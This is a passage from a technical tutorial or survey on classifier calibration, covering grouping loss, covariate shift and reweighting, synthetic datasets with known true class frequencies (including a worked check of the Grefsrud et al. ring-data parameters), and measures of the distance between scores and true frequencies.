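| ViT B-16 | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Inception | 27.3% | 0.200 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| GoogLeNet | 23.3% | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| AlexNet | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Isotonic regression reduced the calibration loss of every network to 0.001 or less and left the grouping loss almost unchanged. ConvNeXt Tiny started with a fairly low calibration loss, but its grouping loss was at least twice as large. After recalibration, its reliability diagram looked fine, although it was strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on another. AlexNet's low grouping loss estimate is harder to interpret because it is a lower bound, which may be low because the tree missed the relevant differences.

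The networks showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarly, a language model that sorts questions by topic showed grouping loss on topics it had not been trained on, but there was no evidence of any on the topics it had been trained on. A classifier that looks good on familiar inputs may therefore have a large grouping loss on new ones. The networks classified some ImageNet-R renditions, such as sketches, more accurately than their scores implied, and others, such as tattoos and embroidery, less accurately. A network recalibrated on all of ImageNet-R would thus be miscalibrated on a collection with a higher proportion of tattoos.

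If we know which groups may become more common, a classifier can stay calibrated without matching the true frequency at every input. Suppose a classifier is calibrated separately among patients with narrowed arteries and patients with clear arteries. It stays calibrated when only the shares of the two groups change, because in each group a proportion p of the patients with score p falls ill. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues extended this idea to a very large number of overlapping groups and called it multicalibration. Calibration within each group does not guarantee calibration when the patients within a group change, for example if those with narrowed arteries become older.

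### Covariate shift can disappear in a summary

Patients with the same score from the constant classifier do not fall ill equally often everywhere. Keeping only that score discards information about the patient, as leaving out the scan does, and this turns the covariate shift into a concept shift.

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) examines this problem when estimating the share of class 1 in a new population without labels. Under covariate shift, the share is simply the average of ν(x) over the new inputs, but ν is hard to estimate in practice. A simpler method is to replace x with the answer to a yes-or-no question, look up how often class 1 occurs for each answer in the old population, and count the answers in the new one.

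In Tasche's example, class 1 makes up 30% of the old population, and the single feature x is normally distributed in each class with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 in class 0 and 1.5 in class 1. In the new population, x has a mean of 2.5 and the same overall variance as in the old one. The average of ν(x) over the new population is then 0.76. For the simple method, suppose we split the cases at x = 1.3, where ν(x) is about 0.5. In the old population, class 1 has a frequency of 0.72 above this threshold and 0.17 below it. About 84% of the new population is above it, so the method gives 0.84 × 0.72 + 0.16 × 0.17 = 0.63. This is too low because the new cases above 1.3 are, on average, further above it than the old ones were, and moving the threshold does not solve the problem.

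Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The distribution of any summary of the inputs within each class therefore stays the same too, so methods for label shift can safely use a simplified input. Tasche proves that under covariate shift, the class frequencies given a summary stay the same in general only if the summary is sufficient, meaning that it retains everything in x that is informative about the class. This result assumes that the new population contains no inputs that are impossible in the old one. The score is sufficient if all patients with the same score have the same true class frequency, or equivalently, if the grouping loss is zero. A single recalibration is then enough for every mix of the old inputs.

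### Reweighting the old labels

When ν is unknown, the main alternative is to aim for calibration in one particular new population, using the density ratio w(x) = p_use(x)/p_train(x) to weight the old cases as Pampari and Ermon do. For any quantity L that we can calculate from an input and its label, such as the squared error of the score,

E_use[L(X, Y)] = E_train[w(X) · L(X, Y)].

The joint probability of an input and its label is p(x)P(y | x). Covariate shift changes p(x) but not P(y | x), so P(y | x) cancels from the ratio of the new joint probability to the old one, leaving p_new(x) / p_old(x). We can therefore calculate an average for the new population by weighting each old labelled case by this ratio. The frequency of class 1 in a bin becomes Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the ratio for case i, yᵢ is its label (0 or 1), and the sums run over the old cases in the bin.

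Suppose the hospital has 50 patients with narrowed arteries, of whom 45 fell ill, and 50 with clear arteries, of whom 5 did. The weights for the practice are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The reweighted frequency is (1.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 5)/(1.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 50) = 0.74, which is the correct frequency for the practice. Replacing the score 0.5 with 0.74 calibrates the classifier there, but a third town would need new weights and a new score. All patients at the practice also still share one score, and the grouping loss remains 0.10.

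People commonly estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell which population an input comes from. With equal numbers of patients from both places, a patient with narrowed arteries comes from the practice with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615, and the weight is 0.615/0.385 = 1.6. Training this classifier requires no disease labels, so there is often plenty of data. But its probabilities have to be right at each input, since errors in them become errors in the weights.

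Pampari and Ermon also tested the method on photographs. In one test they took two classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and changed the ratio between them from 1:4 to 4:1. (This is a covariate shift only to the extent that each photograph leaves no doubt about its class.) In others they used photographs of 31 kinds of objects, taken either from Amazon or with a high-quality camera, and had to estimate the weights. With Platt scaling as the recalibration method, they obtained the following calibration errors on the new images:

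| Change of images | No recalibration | Old labels, unweighted | Old labels, weighted | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ratio 1:4 to 4:1 (exact weights) | 0.134 | 0.163 | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| Camera to Amazon (estimated weights) | 0.147 | 0.278 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| Amazon to camera (estimated weights) | 0.038 | 0.082 | 0.125 | 0.105 |

In the first two rows, the weighted method does almost as well as recalibration with labels from the new images, while ordinary recalibration makes things worse. In the last row, leaving the scores unchanged works best. Pampari and Ermon suspect that there were too few camera images to estimate good weights or to recalibrate reliably. In another test, they added artificial noise to exact weights, and enough noise also made the weighted method worse than no recalibration.

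### Large weights and missing inputs

The guarantee in *Distribution-free binary classification* for exactly known weights between L and U shows what reweighting costs in the worst case. With probability at least 1 − α, the reweighted frequency in each of B bins differs from the true frequency in the new population by at most

C (U/L)² √(B ln(6B/α)/(2n)),

where n is the number of old cases and C is a fixed constant. (The bins must hold roughly equal numbers of old cases, and n must not be too small.) For the hospital and the practice, U/L is 4 and the factor (U/L)² is 16. To compensate for it, the hospital would need 16² = 256 times as many patients. If the weights are only estimates, the error still goes to zero as the data grow, provided that the estimates converge to the true weights at all inputs. Whether they do depends on assumptions about the two populations.

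The worst case is much too pessimistic for this example. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of cases by the average of w², which is 1.36 here. By this rule, 1,000 hospital patients, after weighting, give about as precise an estimate as 735 patients from the practice.

Larger shifts can cause a much greater loss. Suppose one feature follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both populations, but its mean is m standard deviations higher in the new one. The average of w² is then exp(m²). For m = 1, 1,000 old cases are worth 368 new ones. For m = 2 they are worth 18, and for m = 3 less than one, because nearly all the weight falls on a handful of extreme cases. Many small shifts also add up. If 20 independent features each shift by half a standard deviation, 1,000 cases are worth about 7. The guarantee does not apply here, because the ratio of two such normal densities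 has no upper bound.

If an input occurs only in the new population, there is no old label to reweight. Pampari and Ermon try to avoid both problems by calculating the weights from learned features that look similar in the two populations, so that the ratios are smaller and the supports overlap more. They say that this can reduce the error of ordinary recalibration but not eliminate it. By Tasche's result, however, such features may lose the covariate shift property. Selecting features with the same distribution at the hospital and the practice could remove the coronary scan, because this is exactly where the two places differ. All weights would then be 1, and the reweighted frequency would stay at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.74.

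### When a shift does no harm

Not every covariate shift changes calibration. The frequency of class 1 at a score is the average of ν(x) among the inputs with that score, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* proves that calibration stays the same if and only if this average does. In its example, a single feature x has mean −0.5 in the old population and 0.5 in the new one. The score is 1 − 0.25x² and the true class frequency ν(x) is 1 − 0.5|x| (for x between −2 and 2, where both are valid probabilities). The inputs x = −1 and x = 1 both have score 0.75 and ν(x) = 0.5, so at this score the frequency of class 1 is 0.5 and the classifier is miscalibrated by 0.25, both before and after the shift.

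In this example the grouping loss is zero, because inputs with the same score always have the same ν. Replacing every score s with 1 − √(1 − s) gives ν(x), and the classifier is then calibrated under any shift between −2 and 2.

The same paper's method tries to create this situation during training. It adds a network output that estimates ν(x) from the old labels, and penalises the network if, among inputs with similar scores, the average estimate differs between the old and new populations. This avoids density ratios, but the estimates for new inputs still come from old labels. If those estimates are wrong, their averages can agree even though the average true frequencies differ.

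The researchers tested the method on two simulated covariate shifts in two dimensions, with 400 points from each population. In the first, both populations are normal with variance 5 in each direction, and the mean moves from (0, 0) to (2, 2). This is a moderate shift, for which the rule of thumb gives about 80 effective points. In the second, the points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 5, which moves by 1 in both directions. The old and new squares overlap in an area of 16 out of 25, so 36% of the new population lies outside the old support. The method reduced the calibration error in both simulations, but in the second the reduction must depend partly on how the network extrapolates to points unlike those it was trained on.

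On real images of digits, the improvement was large but incomplete. The researchers trained networks on two collections of digits and tested them on a third. For a small network called LeNet-5, the calibration errors were:

| New collection | No correction | *Expectation Consistency Loss* | Using labels from the new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten) | 27.3% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| USPS (handwritten) | 22.9% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
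| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.9% | 21.5% | 1.0% |

On the house numbers, a method based on importance weighting left the error at 63.7%, and the best competing method reached 23.7%. An error of 21.5% is still far too high for anyone who wants to act on the scores.

### Realistic image shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues (2025) compare a wider range of methods on realistic shifts. They combine five ways of training a network with ten ways of recalibrating it afterwards, and test them on eight tasks with between 2 and 345 classes. In four of the tasks, the class proportions also change, so these are not pure covariate shifts, and even scores equal to the old ν(x) might have needed correction.

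For single networks, the most effective approach was to add a few unrelated images to the data used for recalibration. These were pictures of textures, which belong to none of the classes. Networks that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, both with and without the shift. Averaging the predictions of several networks also improved calibration in both cases, and it worked best when each network was first recalibrated without the unrelated images.

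Grouping loss helps explain why better calibration after the shift often meant worse calibration on the original images. A method that adjusts only the score has to give all patients with a score of 0.5 the same new value. The correct value is 0.5 at the hospital and 0.74 at the practice, so no single value is right for both. To be right for both, a method has to use more of the input than the score. One technique in the study also uses how far an image lies from the training images.

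## Computing the true frequency for synthetic data

Researchers who write the program that generates their data can calculate ν(x) at any input, even one the program almost never produces. The program can draw a class and then an input from that class, or an input and then its label.

### Drawing the class first

Suppose we simulate patients with a single feature, systolic blood pressure, and set the share who develop heart disease at 30%. Blood pressure is normally distributed with a mean of 150 among patients who fall ill and 130 among those who don't, and the standard deviation is 15 in both groups. For each patient, the program draws the class and then a blood pressure from that class's distribution.

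The true class frequency follows from Bayes' rule:

ν(x) = π₁p₁(x) / (π₁p₁(x) + π₀p₀(x)).

Here π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two classes, and p₁(x) and p₀(x) are the densities of the input within each class. The numerator measures how often the program produces an ill patient with input x, and the denominator measures how often it produces any patient with that input. At a blood pressure of 150, the density among healthy patients is 0.41 times the density among ill ones, so ν(150) = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.41) = 0.51.

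We can also write the rule in terms of odds:

ν(x)/(1 − ν(x)) = (π₁/π₀) × (p₁(x)/p₀(x)).

Any factor that the two densities share cancels in this ratio, which saves a lot of work in the examples below.

With this method, the researcher sets the class shares and the distribution of inputs within each class. Together these determine ν(x), so the researcher can't choose it separately. Changing the class shares produces a label shift. For example, if the share of ill patients rises to 60%, ν(150) rises from 0.51 to 0.78.

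### Drawing the input first

The program can instead draw a blood pressure from any distribution p(x) and then draw its label from a chosen ν(x), as in the earlier test with simulated labels for real patients. A common choice is the logistic function, ν(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−a − bx)), because its values always lie between 0 and 1.

Now we fix p(x) and ν(x) separately, and the class shares follow from them. This makes it easy to simulate a covariate shift. To go from the hospital to the seaside practice, we draw higher blood pressures and keep the formula for ν(x) the same.

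Either method can produce any data set that the other can, because P(y)p(x | y) and p(x)P(y | x) are the same joint probability. In the blood pressure example, Bayes' rule gives a logistic function with log-odds of −0.85 + 0.089(x − 140). If we draw blood pressures from the two bell curves combined and then draw labels from this function, the data have the same distribution as before. Researchers can therefore generate training data class by class, take ν(x) from Bayes' rule, and test a classifier on inputs from a different p(x). They don't need labels for the test inputs if they only want to compare scores with ν(x).

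### Two data sets of rings

Grefsrud and colleagues generated two data sets, A and B, of points in a plane. They wanted smooth, unbounded, non-Gaussian distributions with a lot of overlap between the classes. For each point, the program first picks one of two classes with equal probability, then a uniformly random angle, and finally the distance r from the centre. The distance follows a gamma distribution that depends on the class, so each class forms a blurred ring. Each data set has 10,000 points for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

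A gamma distribution with shape k and scale θ has the density

p(r) = r^(k − 1) e^(−r/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k),

where Γ(k) = (k − 1)! for whole numbers k. A larger shape moves the peak away from zero, a larger scale stretches the whole curve, and the mean is kθ.

This is the density of the distance. To get the density at a point in the plane, we have to spread it over a circle of circumference 2πr, so we divide by 2πr. Since we do the same for both classes, the factor cancels in Bayes' rule, and so do the equal class shares. Therefore ν depends only on r:

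ν(r) = p₁(r) / (p₁(r) + p₀(r)).

### A discrepancy in the parameters

The paper gives the (shape, scale) parameters of the two classes as (5, 2) and (3, 6) for dataset A and (3, 2) and (3, 4) for dataset B. These values are inconsistent with the best attainable accuracy the paper reports, which is the accuracy of a classifier that knows ν and always picks the more likely class.

Take dataset B as printed. The two densities are equal at r = 4 ln 8 ≈ 8.3, so the best classifier picks the (3, 2) class inside this circle and the (3, 4) class outside. About 78.4% of the first class lies inside and 65.5% of the second lies outside, which gives an accuracy of 72.0%. If we swap shape and scale, the classes become (2, 3) and (4, 3), the boundary moves to r = √54 ≈ 7.3, and the accuracy rises to 73.5%. The first two rows below are our own calculation, and the third is from the paper:

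| Best attainable accuracy | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters as printed | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| Shape and scale swapped | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Reported for the 5,000 validation points | 73.82% | 73.88% |

With 5,000 points, the reported accuracies have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The swapped values are well within one standard error of the reported accuracies, while the printed values differ from them by 4.7 standard errors for A and 3.0 for B.

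The paper's description of the data also supports the swap. Grefsrud and colleagues write that they chose the two data sets because the class frequencies behave differently where the tails begin, around r = 30 in A and r = 20 in B. With the printed parameters, the second class comes to dominate in both. The curves behave differently only after the swap, and the curve for A then changes direction at exactly r = 30.

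Swapping k and θ is easy to miss because the mean, kθ, stays the same. Notation also differs between sources. The documentation for zfit's *Gamma* calls the shape γ and the scale β, while many textbooks use β for the rate, which is one divided by the scale. Reading the second number in the paper as a rate does not help, since the best attainable accuracy for dataset A would then be about 94%.

The order of the classes is probably reversed too, because the paper describes class 1 as more common in the tails of the data, which is true of the second class in each printed pair. The paper's public code should show the values actually used, but the calculation here relies only on the numbers in the paper.

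### The two frequency curves

With shape and scale swapped, we take class 1 to be the class with scale 3 and a shape of 6 in dataset A or 4 in dataset B. Class 0 has shape 2 and scale 5 in A, and shape 2 and scale 3 in B. For dataset A the densities are

p₁(r) = r⁵ e^(−r/3) / 87,480 and p₀(r) = r e^(−r/5) / 25,

because 5! × 3⁶ = 87,480 and 1! × 5² = 25. If we divide p₀ by p₁ and insert the ratio into Bayes' rule, we get

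ν_A(r) = 1 / (1 + 3,499.2 r⁻⁴ e^(2r/15)).

In dataset B both classes have the same scale, so the exponentials cancel. What remains is

ν_B(r) = r² / (54 + r²).

The table shows both curves, along with the number of points we can expect beyond each radius in a training set of 10,000:

| r | ν_A(r) | Training points beyond r in A | ν_B(r) | Training points beyond r in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 8,640 | 0.32 | 7,080 |
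| 10 | 0.43 | 6,420 | 0.65 | 3,640 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 2,180 | 0.88 | 553 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 422 | 0.94 | 54 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 58 | 0.97 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| 63 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.99 | below 0.01 |
| 80 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.992 | below 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 0.995 | below 0.001 |

In both data sets, class 1 at first becomes more common as we move out from the centre. In B its frequency keeps rising however far out we go, but in A it peaks at 0.81 and then falls towards zero, because the density of class 0 has the larger scale and shrinks more slowly. Almost all of this fall happens where there are no training points. On average, only one training set in two or three contains a point beyond r = 63, where the classes are equally common again.

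Besides the ordinary test set, Grefsrud and colleagues use two grids of out-of-distribution inputs, each with 130 points at 26 distances in five directions. The distances range from 80 to 120 in the near grid and from 700 to 1,000 in the far grid. In the near grid, ν_A falls from 0.21 to 0.007 while ν_B stays above 0.99. In the far grid, ν_A is practically 0 and ν_B practically 1.

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, point out that a classifier can put all the probability on the more likely class and still reach the highest possible accuracy. On dataset A, such a classifier would always be certain and right 74% of the time.

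### Counting labels in cells

Many simulators are too complicated for us to write down formulas for p₁(x) and p₀(x), even though we can run them as often as we like. For example, a program that simulates particle collisions may take thousands of random steps before it outputs the measurements x.

The obvious way to estimate ν is to generate many cases, divide the input space into small cells, and compute the share of class 1 in each cell. With n cases in a cell, the standard error is √(ν(1 − ν)/n). At ν = 0.5, a 95% margin of ±0.01 requires 1.96 × √(0.25/n) = 0.01, so n is about 9,600. At ν = 0.05 or 0.95, about 1,800 cases are enough for the same margin.

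These counts are per cell, and the total can be far larger. Suppose we did not know the formula for ν_A and wanted to estimate it near r = 63 from a ring of width 1. Only about 8.6 in a million points fall into this ring, so we would have to generate more than a billion points. We could use the whole ring only if we knew that ν is the same in every direction. If we used square cells of width 1 instead, each would cover about 1/400 of the ring, and we would need more than 400 billion points.

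Each extra feature multiplies the number of cells, as it multiplied the number of possible inputs at the hospital. With 20 intervals per feature and 9,600 cases in each cell, we need about 4 million cases for two features and 31 billion for five, even if the cases are spread evenly.

Larger cells need fewer cases, but they introduce a bias. The share of class 1 in a cell estimates the average of ν over the cell, weighted by how common each input is, and this can differ from ν at the centre. In dataset B, ν_B(2.5) = 0.104. The share of class 1 between r = 0 and r = 5 is 0.151, so a cell of this width is off by 0.047 even with unlimited data. A cell from 1.25 to 3.75 has a share of 0.114 and is off by only 0.011. For narrow cells of width h, the bias is roughly

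(h²/24) × (ν″ + 2ν′p′/p),

where p is the density of the inputs and the primes are derivatives with respect to r. The first term comes from the curvature of ν, and the second arises because inputs on one side of the cell are more common than on the other. Halving the width cuts the bias to about a quarter but leaves only half as many cases in a ring, or a quarter as many in a square cell. A practical check is to repeat the estimate with cells half as wide. If the results change by much more than the standard error, the cells were too wide.

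In the tail, many cells are empty and give no estimate. Cells with very few cases can be more misleading. If a cell contains three cases and all belong to class 1, the estimated frequency is 1 and the standard error formula gives 0. Yet a true frequency of only 0.37 would produce the same result 5% of the time. Researchers should therefore report the number of cases in each cell and leave out cells with too few.

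### Drawing labels again at the same input

Some simulators can draw the label repeatedly from the same input. For example, we can run a weather model 1,000 times from the same state of the atmosphere, add small random disturbances to each run, and count how often it rains the next day. The fraction of runs with rain estimates ν(x) for exactly this x, so the estimate has no bias from the width of a cell.

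The number of runs also doesn't depend on how rare the input is. Drawing 9,600 labels for each of 100 test inputs takes 960,000 runs, even if all the inputs are far out in the tail. If each run takes a lot of compute, we can use fewer labels and allow for the error in the reference. With 100 labels at ν = 0.5, the standard error is 0.05, so even a perfect score would appear to be off by about 0.04 on average.

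A program that draws the class first can't do this directly, because x is its output, and running it again with the same class gives a different x. But we can still estimate the true frequency at x if the last random step has a known density. Suppose a complicated program simulates each patient's actual blood pressure z, and the measured value x is z plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 5. We can then estimate p₁(x) by averaging the density of an error of size x − z over all simulated ill patients. The same calculation for healthy patients gives p₀(x), and we use Bayes' rule to get the frequency of illness at x. This method doesn't need cells, although for an extreme x the averages depend on the few simulated patients whose z is close to it.

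### Very small densities

Even with exact formulas, computing Bayes' rule can fail because the densities in the tail are too small to store. In single precision, a number format common in neural network software, positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ become zero. At r = 700, where the far grid of Grefsrud and colleagues begins, e^(−r/5) is about 10⁻⁶¹ and e^(−r/3) is about 10⁻¹⁰¹, so both densities become zero and Bayes' rule gives 0/0.

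Double precision can store numbers down to about 10⁻³²³, which is enough for the rings but not always for data with many features. For example, an input density that is the product of 1,000 factors of 0.1 is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too small to store.

The remedy is to add and subtract logarithms and convert to a frequency only at the end. For dataset A, the log-odds are

ln(ν_A/(1 − ν_A)) = 4 ln r − 2r/15 − 8.16.

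At r = 700 this equals −75.3, and ν_A is about 2 × 10⁻³³. If a class consists of several clusters, we have to add their densities before taking the logarithm. We subtract the largest log-density from all of them, add up the exponentials, take the logarithm of the sum, and add the largest log-density back. Small densities can also cause numerical errors inside a classifier, and Grefsrud and colleagues suspect this happened in one of the six classifiers they test.

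### One dimension, many data sets

In *Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators*, Pan, Kuo and colleagues (2021) used the class-first method to find out which features of a problem make ν hard to learn. Each of their one-dimensional data sets had two normally distributed classes with opposite means. They tried nine class shares, ten distances between the means and ten spreads for each class, giving 9,000 combinations. For each combination, they generated 10,000 points, trained a neural network, and compared its scores with ν(x) at about 140 equally spaced inputs between −35 and 35.

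The class shares made little difference. Errors were largest where training points were few and one class was much more common than the other. Pan and colleagues call the second condition sparsity and measure it by

|π₁p₁(x) − π₂p₂(x)| / (π₁p₁(x) + π₂p₂(x)).

By Bayes' rule, this equals |2ν(x) − 1|, which is 0 if both classes are equally common at x and 1 if only one occurs there.

In one of their examples, a narrow class is centred at −7 and a wide one at 7. The wide class's density falls more slowly, so almost all points far enough to the left belong to it, even though its centre is on the right. The network was badly wrong below −10, where there were few training points. As in dataset A, which class is more common changes where data are scarce.

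The even spacing of the test inputs also affects the average error. If both classes have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are −5 and 5, nearly all the data lie within 12 of the 70 units that the test covers, so the average error mostly measures how the network extrapolates. The researchers also recorded the density at each test input, so they can examine common and rare inputs separately.

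### Images with a known frequency

In high dimensions, the densities are the main obstacle, because nobody can write down the distribution of, for example, all photographs of a cat. Pan and colleagues avoid this by setting up the problem in two dimensions and then turning each point into a larger input. They do this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after finding that its images lie essentially on a two-dimensional surface. They fit normal distributions to the two-dimensional representations of the digits, draw a class and a point v from that class, and use a function to map v to an image x.

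If the function never maps two different points to the same image, then x determines v, and

P(y | x) = P(y | v) = π_y p(v | y) / p(v).

The function may stretch some areas and compress others, but it does this equally for all classes, so the change in density cancels. The researcher can therefore calculate the true frequency from two coordinates, even though the network receives hundreds of pixel values.

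The function has to be one-to-one. If it maps points with different true frequencies to the same image, the frequency for that image lies in between, as it did for patients without the coronary scan. The same problem arises if we add random noise to the pixels after mapping v to the image, because several points may then have produced the network's input, and we have to average over them.

A simpler way to add dimensions is to give each point in the rings 50 extra noise features with the same distribution in both classes. Their densities cancel in Bayes' rule, so ν_A and ν_B don't change. A classifier now has to learn that only two of its 52 features matter.

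*Deep Probability Estimation* (Liu et al., 2022) uses real photographs of faces and replaces only the labels. Each label is drawn from a known probability that depends on the person's age. For example, if the probability of a disease is the age divided by 100, a photograph of a 60-year-old gets label 1 with probability 0.6. A network has to estimate the age from the image and learn how the risk depends on it, without being given the probabilities.

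Photographs of faces are closer to medical images than the rings are, but the assigned probability equals ν(x) only to the extent that the photograph reveals the person's age. A 50-year-old is assigned a probability of 0.5 and a 70-year-old 0.7. If a certain kind of face belongs equally often to people of either age, the frequency given the photograph is 0.6. A network that outputs 0.6 is right, but it would seem to be off by 0.1 every time if compared with the assigned probabilities.

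### What synthetic data leave out

Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising their results beyond their data sets and the methods they tested. With two features and a smooth frequency curve, their problem is much simpler than most real ones. The rings are still not easy to learn, since none of the classifiers naturally represents a circle. A different geometry could change which classifier does best. For example, logistic regression would have exactly the right form for two normal distributions of equal spread, but it would fail on the rings unless it also received r as a feature.

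Synthetic data also lack the flaws of real records. The data from the blood pressure program contain no typing errors, no patients who move away before the ten years are over, and no changes in the definition of heart disease. Researchers can add such flaws, but they first have to think of them and decide how common to make them.

Ambiguous cases may be more common in synthetic data than in real collections. Pan and colleagues note that people who label data tend to leave out cases they are unsure about. A collection of animal photographs may then contain few blurry ones, even if users later upload many. In datasets A and B, by contrast, even the best classifier is wrong for about a quarter of the points, and all of these points remain in the data.

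Images generated from two coordinates vary in only two ways. A network's training set includes a digit on lined paper or a photograph taken at night only if the function that draws the images can produce it. Bayes' rule gives no frequency for images that the function can't produce, because every class has density zero there.

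## Measuring the distance from the true frequency

Once we know ν(x), we can measure how far a score f(x) is from it. All the common measures are zero when f(x) = ν(x), but they differ in which errors they penalize most.

### Errors at a single input

Suppose ν(x) = 0.8 for some patient. The table shows how four measures rate five possible scores:

| Score | Absolute error | Squared error | KL divergence | Hellinger distance |
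|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.193 | 0.227 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.054 | 0.120 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.140 | 0.168 |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.036 | 0.429 | 0.256 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.040 | infinite | 0.325 |

The absolute error, |f − ν|, is the easiest measure to interpret, and its average bounds the calibration error after a shift. However, it doesn't account for where on the scale the error occurs. A score of 0.51 where ν = 0.5 and a score of 0.011 where ν = 0.001 are both off by 0.01, but the second is eleven times the true frequency.

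The squared error, (f − ν)², gives large errors more weight. If a classifier is off by 0.5 for 1% of patients and exact for the rest, its mean squared error is 0.0025, the same as if it were off by 0.05 for everybody. Near 0 and 1, the squared error can be small even when the mistake is serious. If the classifier gives a score of 0 where ν = 0.01, the squared error is only 0.0001, even though that score rules out something that happens to one patient in a hundred.

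The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(ν‖f) = ν ln(ν/f) + (1 − ν) ln((1 − ν)/(1 − f)).

The KL divergence measures how much less probability the score f gives to the actual outcomes than the true frequency ν does. If ten patients have ν = 0.8 and eight of them fall ill, the probability of their outcomes is 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0067 under the true frequency, but only 0.95⁸ × 0.05² = 0.0017 under a score of 0.95. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 1.40, so the KL divergence is 0.140 per patient. The divergence is not symmetric, and swapping ν and f would give 0.094.

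If a classifier gives a score of exactly 0 or 1 where ν lies in between, the KL divergence is infinite. Programs often avoid this by moving such scores slightly inwards, but the result then depends on the size of the move. For a score of 1 in the table, moving it by 10⁻⁷ gives a divergence of 2.7, and moving it by 10⁻¹⁵ gives 6.4. A few such inputs can dominate the average and hide how well the classifier does on the rest.

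The Hellinger distance is

H = √(1 − √(νf) − √((1 − ν)(1 − f))).

Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Density Estimation with Neural Networks*, chose the Hellinger distance because it is symmetric and always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to interpret. They estimate the distribution of a continuous quantity, such as a stock return, for which the formula is similar. Because the Hellinger distance has an upper limit, it hardly distinguishes extreme scores from scores of exactly 0 or 1. When ν = 0.8, the Hellinger distance is 0.323 for a score of 0.99999 and 0.325 for a score of 1, while the KL divergences are 1.8 and infinity.

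Which classifier looks better can depend on the measure. In the table, a prediction of 0.99 scores better than one of 0.5 by absolute and squared error, but worse by KL divergence and Hellinger distance.

### Two versions of the Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. At a single input, the label is 1 with probability ν, and the classifier predicts 1 with probability f. Turning one distribution into the other means moving a probability of |f − ν| between 0 and 1, which are a distance of 1 apart, so the Wasserstein-1 distance equals the absolute error |f − ν|. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, gives an equivalent formula, the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. These differ by |f − ν| everywhere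 between 0 and 1, so the area is also |f − ν|.

We can also calculate the distance between the distribution of all scores and the distribution of all true frequencies. Suppose a classifier gets the coronary scans backwards, giving 0.1 to patients with narrowed arteries and 0.9 to those with clear ones. At the hospital, half of the scores are 0.1 and half are 0.9, and the true frequencies are split the same way. The distance between the two distributions is therefore zero, although every score is off by 0.8.

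Grefsrud and colleagues report a Wasserstein-1 distance between "the estimated distribution and the LRFD". This could be the distance between the overall distributions or the average of |f − ν|, though the first seems more likely. They call their KL measure a mean but not this distance, and they cite a paper on comparing two samples that the SciPy documentation also cites. SciPy's function takes two lists of values and ignores which score belongs to which input. However, they describe the ECE as a rough approximation of the distance, which fits the average better. For the classifier that gets the scans backwards, the ECE is 0.8, while the distance between the overall distributions is 0.

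The difference is probably small on their ordinary test points. If the scores rank the inputs in the same order as ν, both versions give the same number, because pairing two lists of numbers in sorted order minimizes the average difference between them. But in dataset A, ν decreases beyond r = 30. If a classifier's scores keep rising there, their order no longer matches that of ν, and the overall version can be smaller than the average error.

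### Log loss and KL divergence

With real data we don't know ν, but we can still compare classifiers by their log loss. This is −ln f for a patient who falls ill and −ln(1 − f) for one who doesn't. Its expected value at an input is

−ν ln f − (1 − ν) ln(1 − f) = [−ν ln ν − (1 − ν) ln(1 − ν)] + KL(ν‖f).

This follows from substituting the formula for the KL divergence, since the terms with ln ν and ln(1 − ν) then cancel. The expression in square brackets is the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable they are even for someone who knows ν.

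For ν = 0.8 the entropy is 0.500. A score of 0.95 has an expected log loss of 0.500 + 0.140 = 0.640, and a score of 0.5 has an expected log loss of 0.500 + 0.193 = 0.693. On the same inputs, the entropy is the same for every classifier, so expected log loss and mean KL divergence rank classifiers in the same order. We can't compare log losses from different populations in this way, because the entropy may differ.

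The squared error against labels has the same structure, with the noise ν(1 − ν) in place of the entropy. The absolute error and the Hellinger distance have no such formula, so averaging a loss over labelled cases isn't enough to rank classifiers by either one.

Knowing ν also greatly reduces the number of labelled patients we need. At an input with ν = 0.8, the difference in log loss between the scores 0.95 and 0.5 has a mean of 0.053 and a standard deviation of 1.18 per patient. It takes about 2,000 labelled patients for the mean difference to reach twice its standard error. With ν, we can calculate the mean difference exactly from the two scores.

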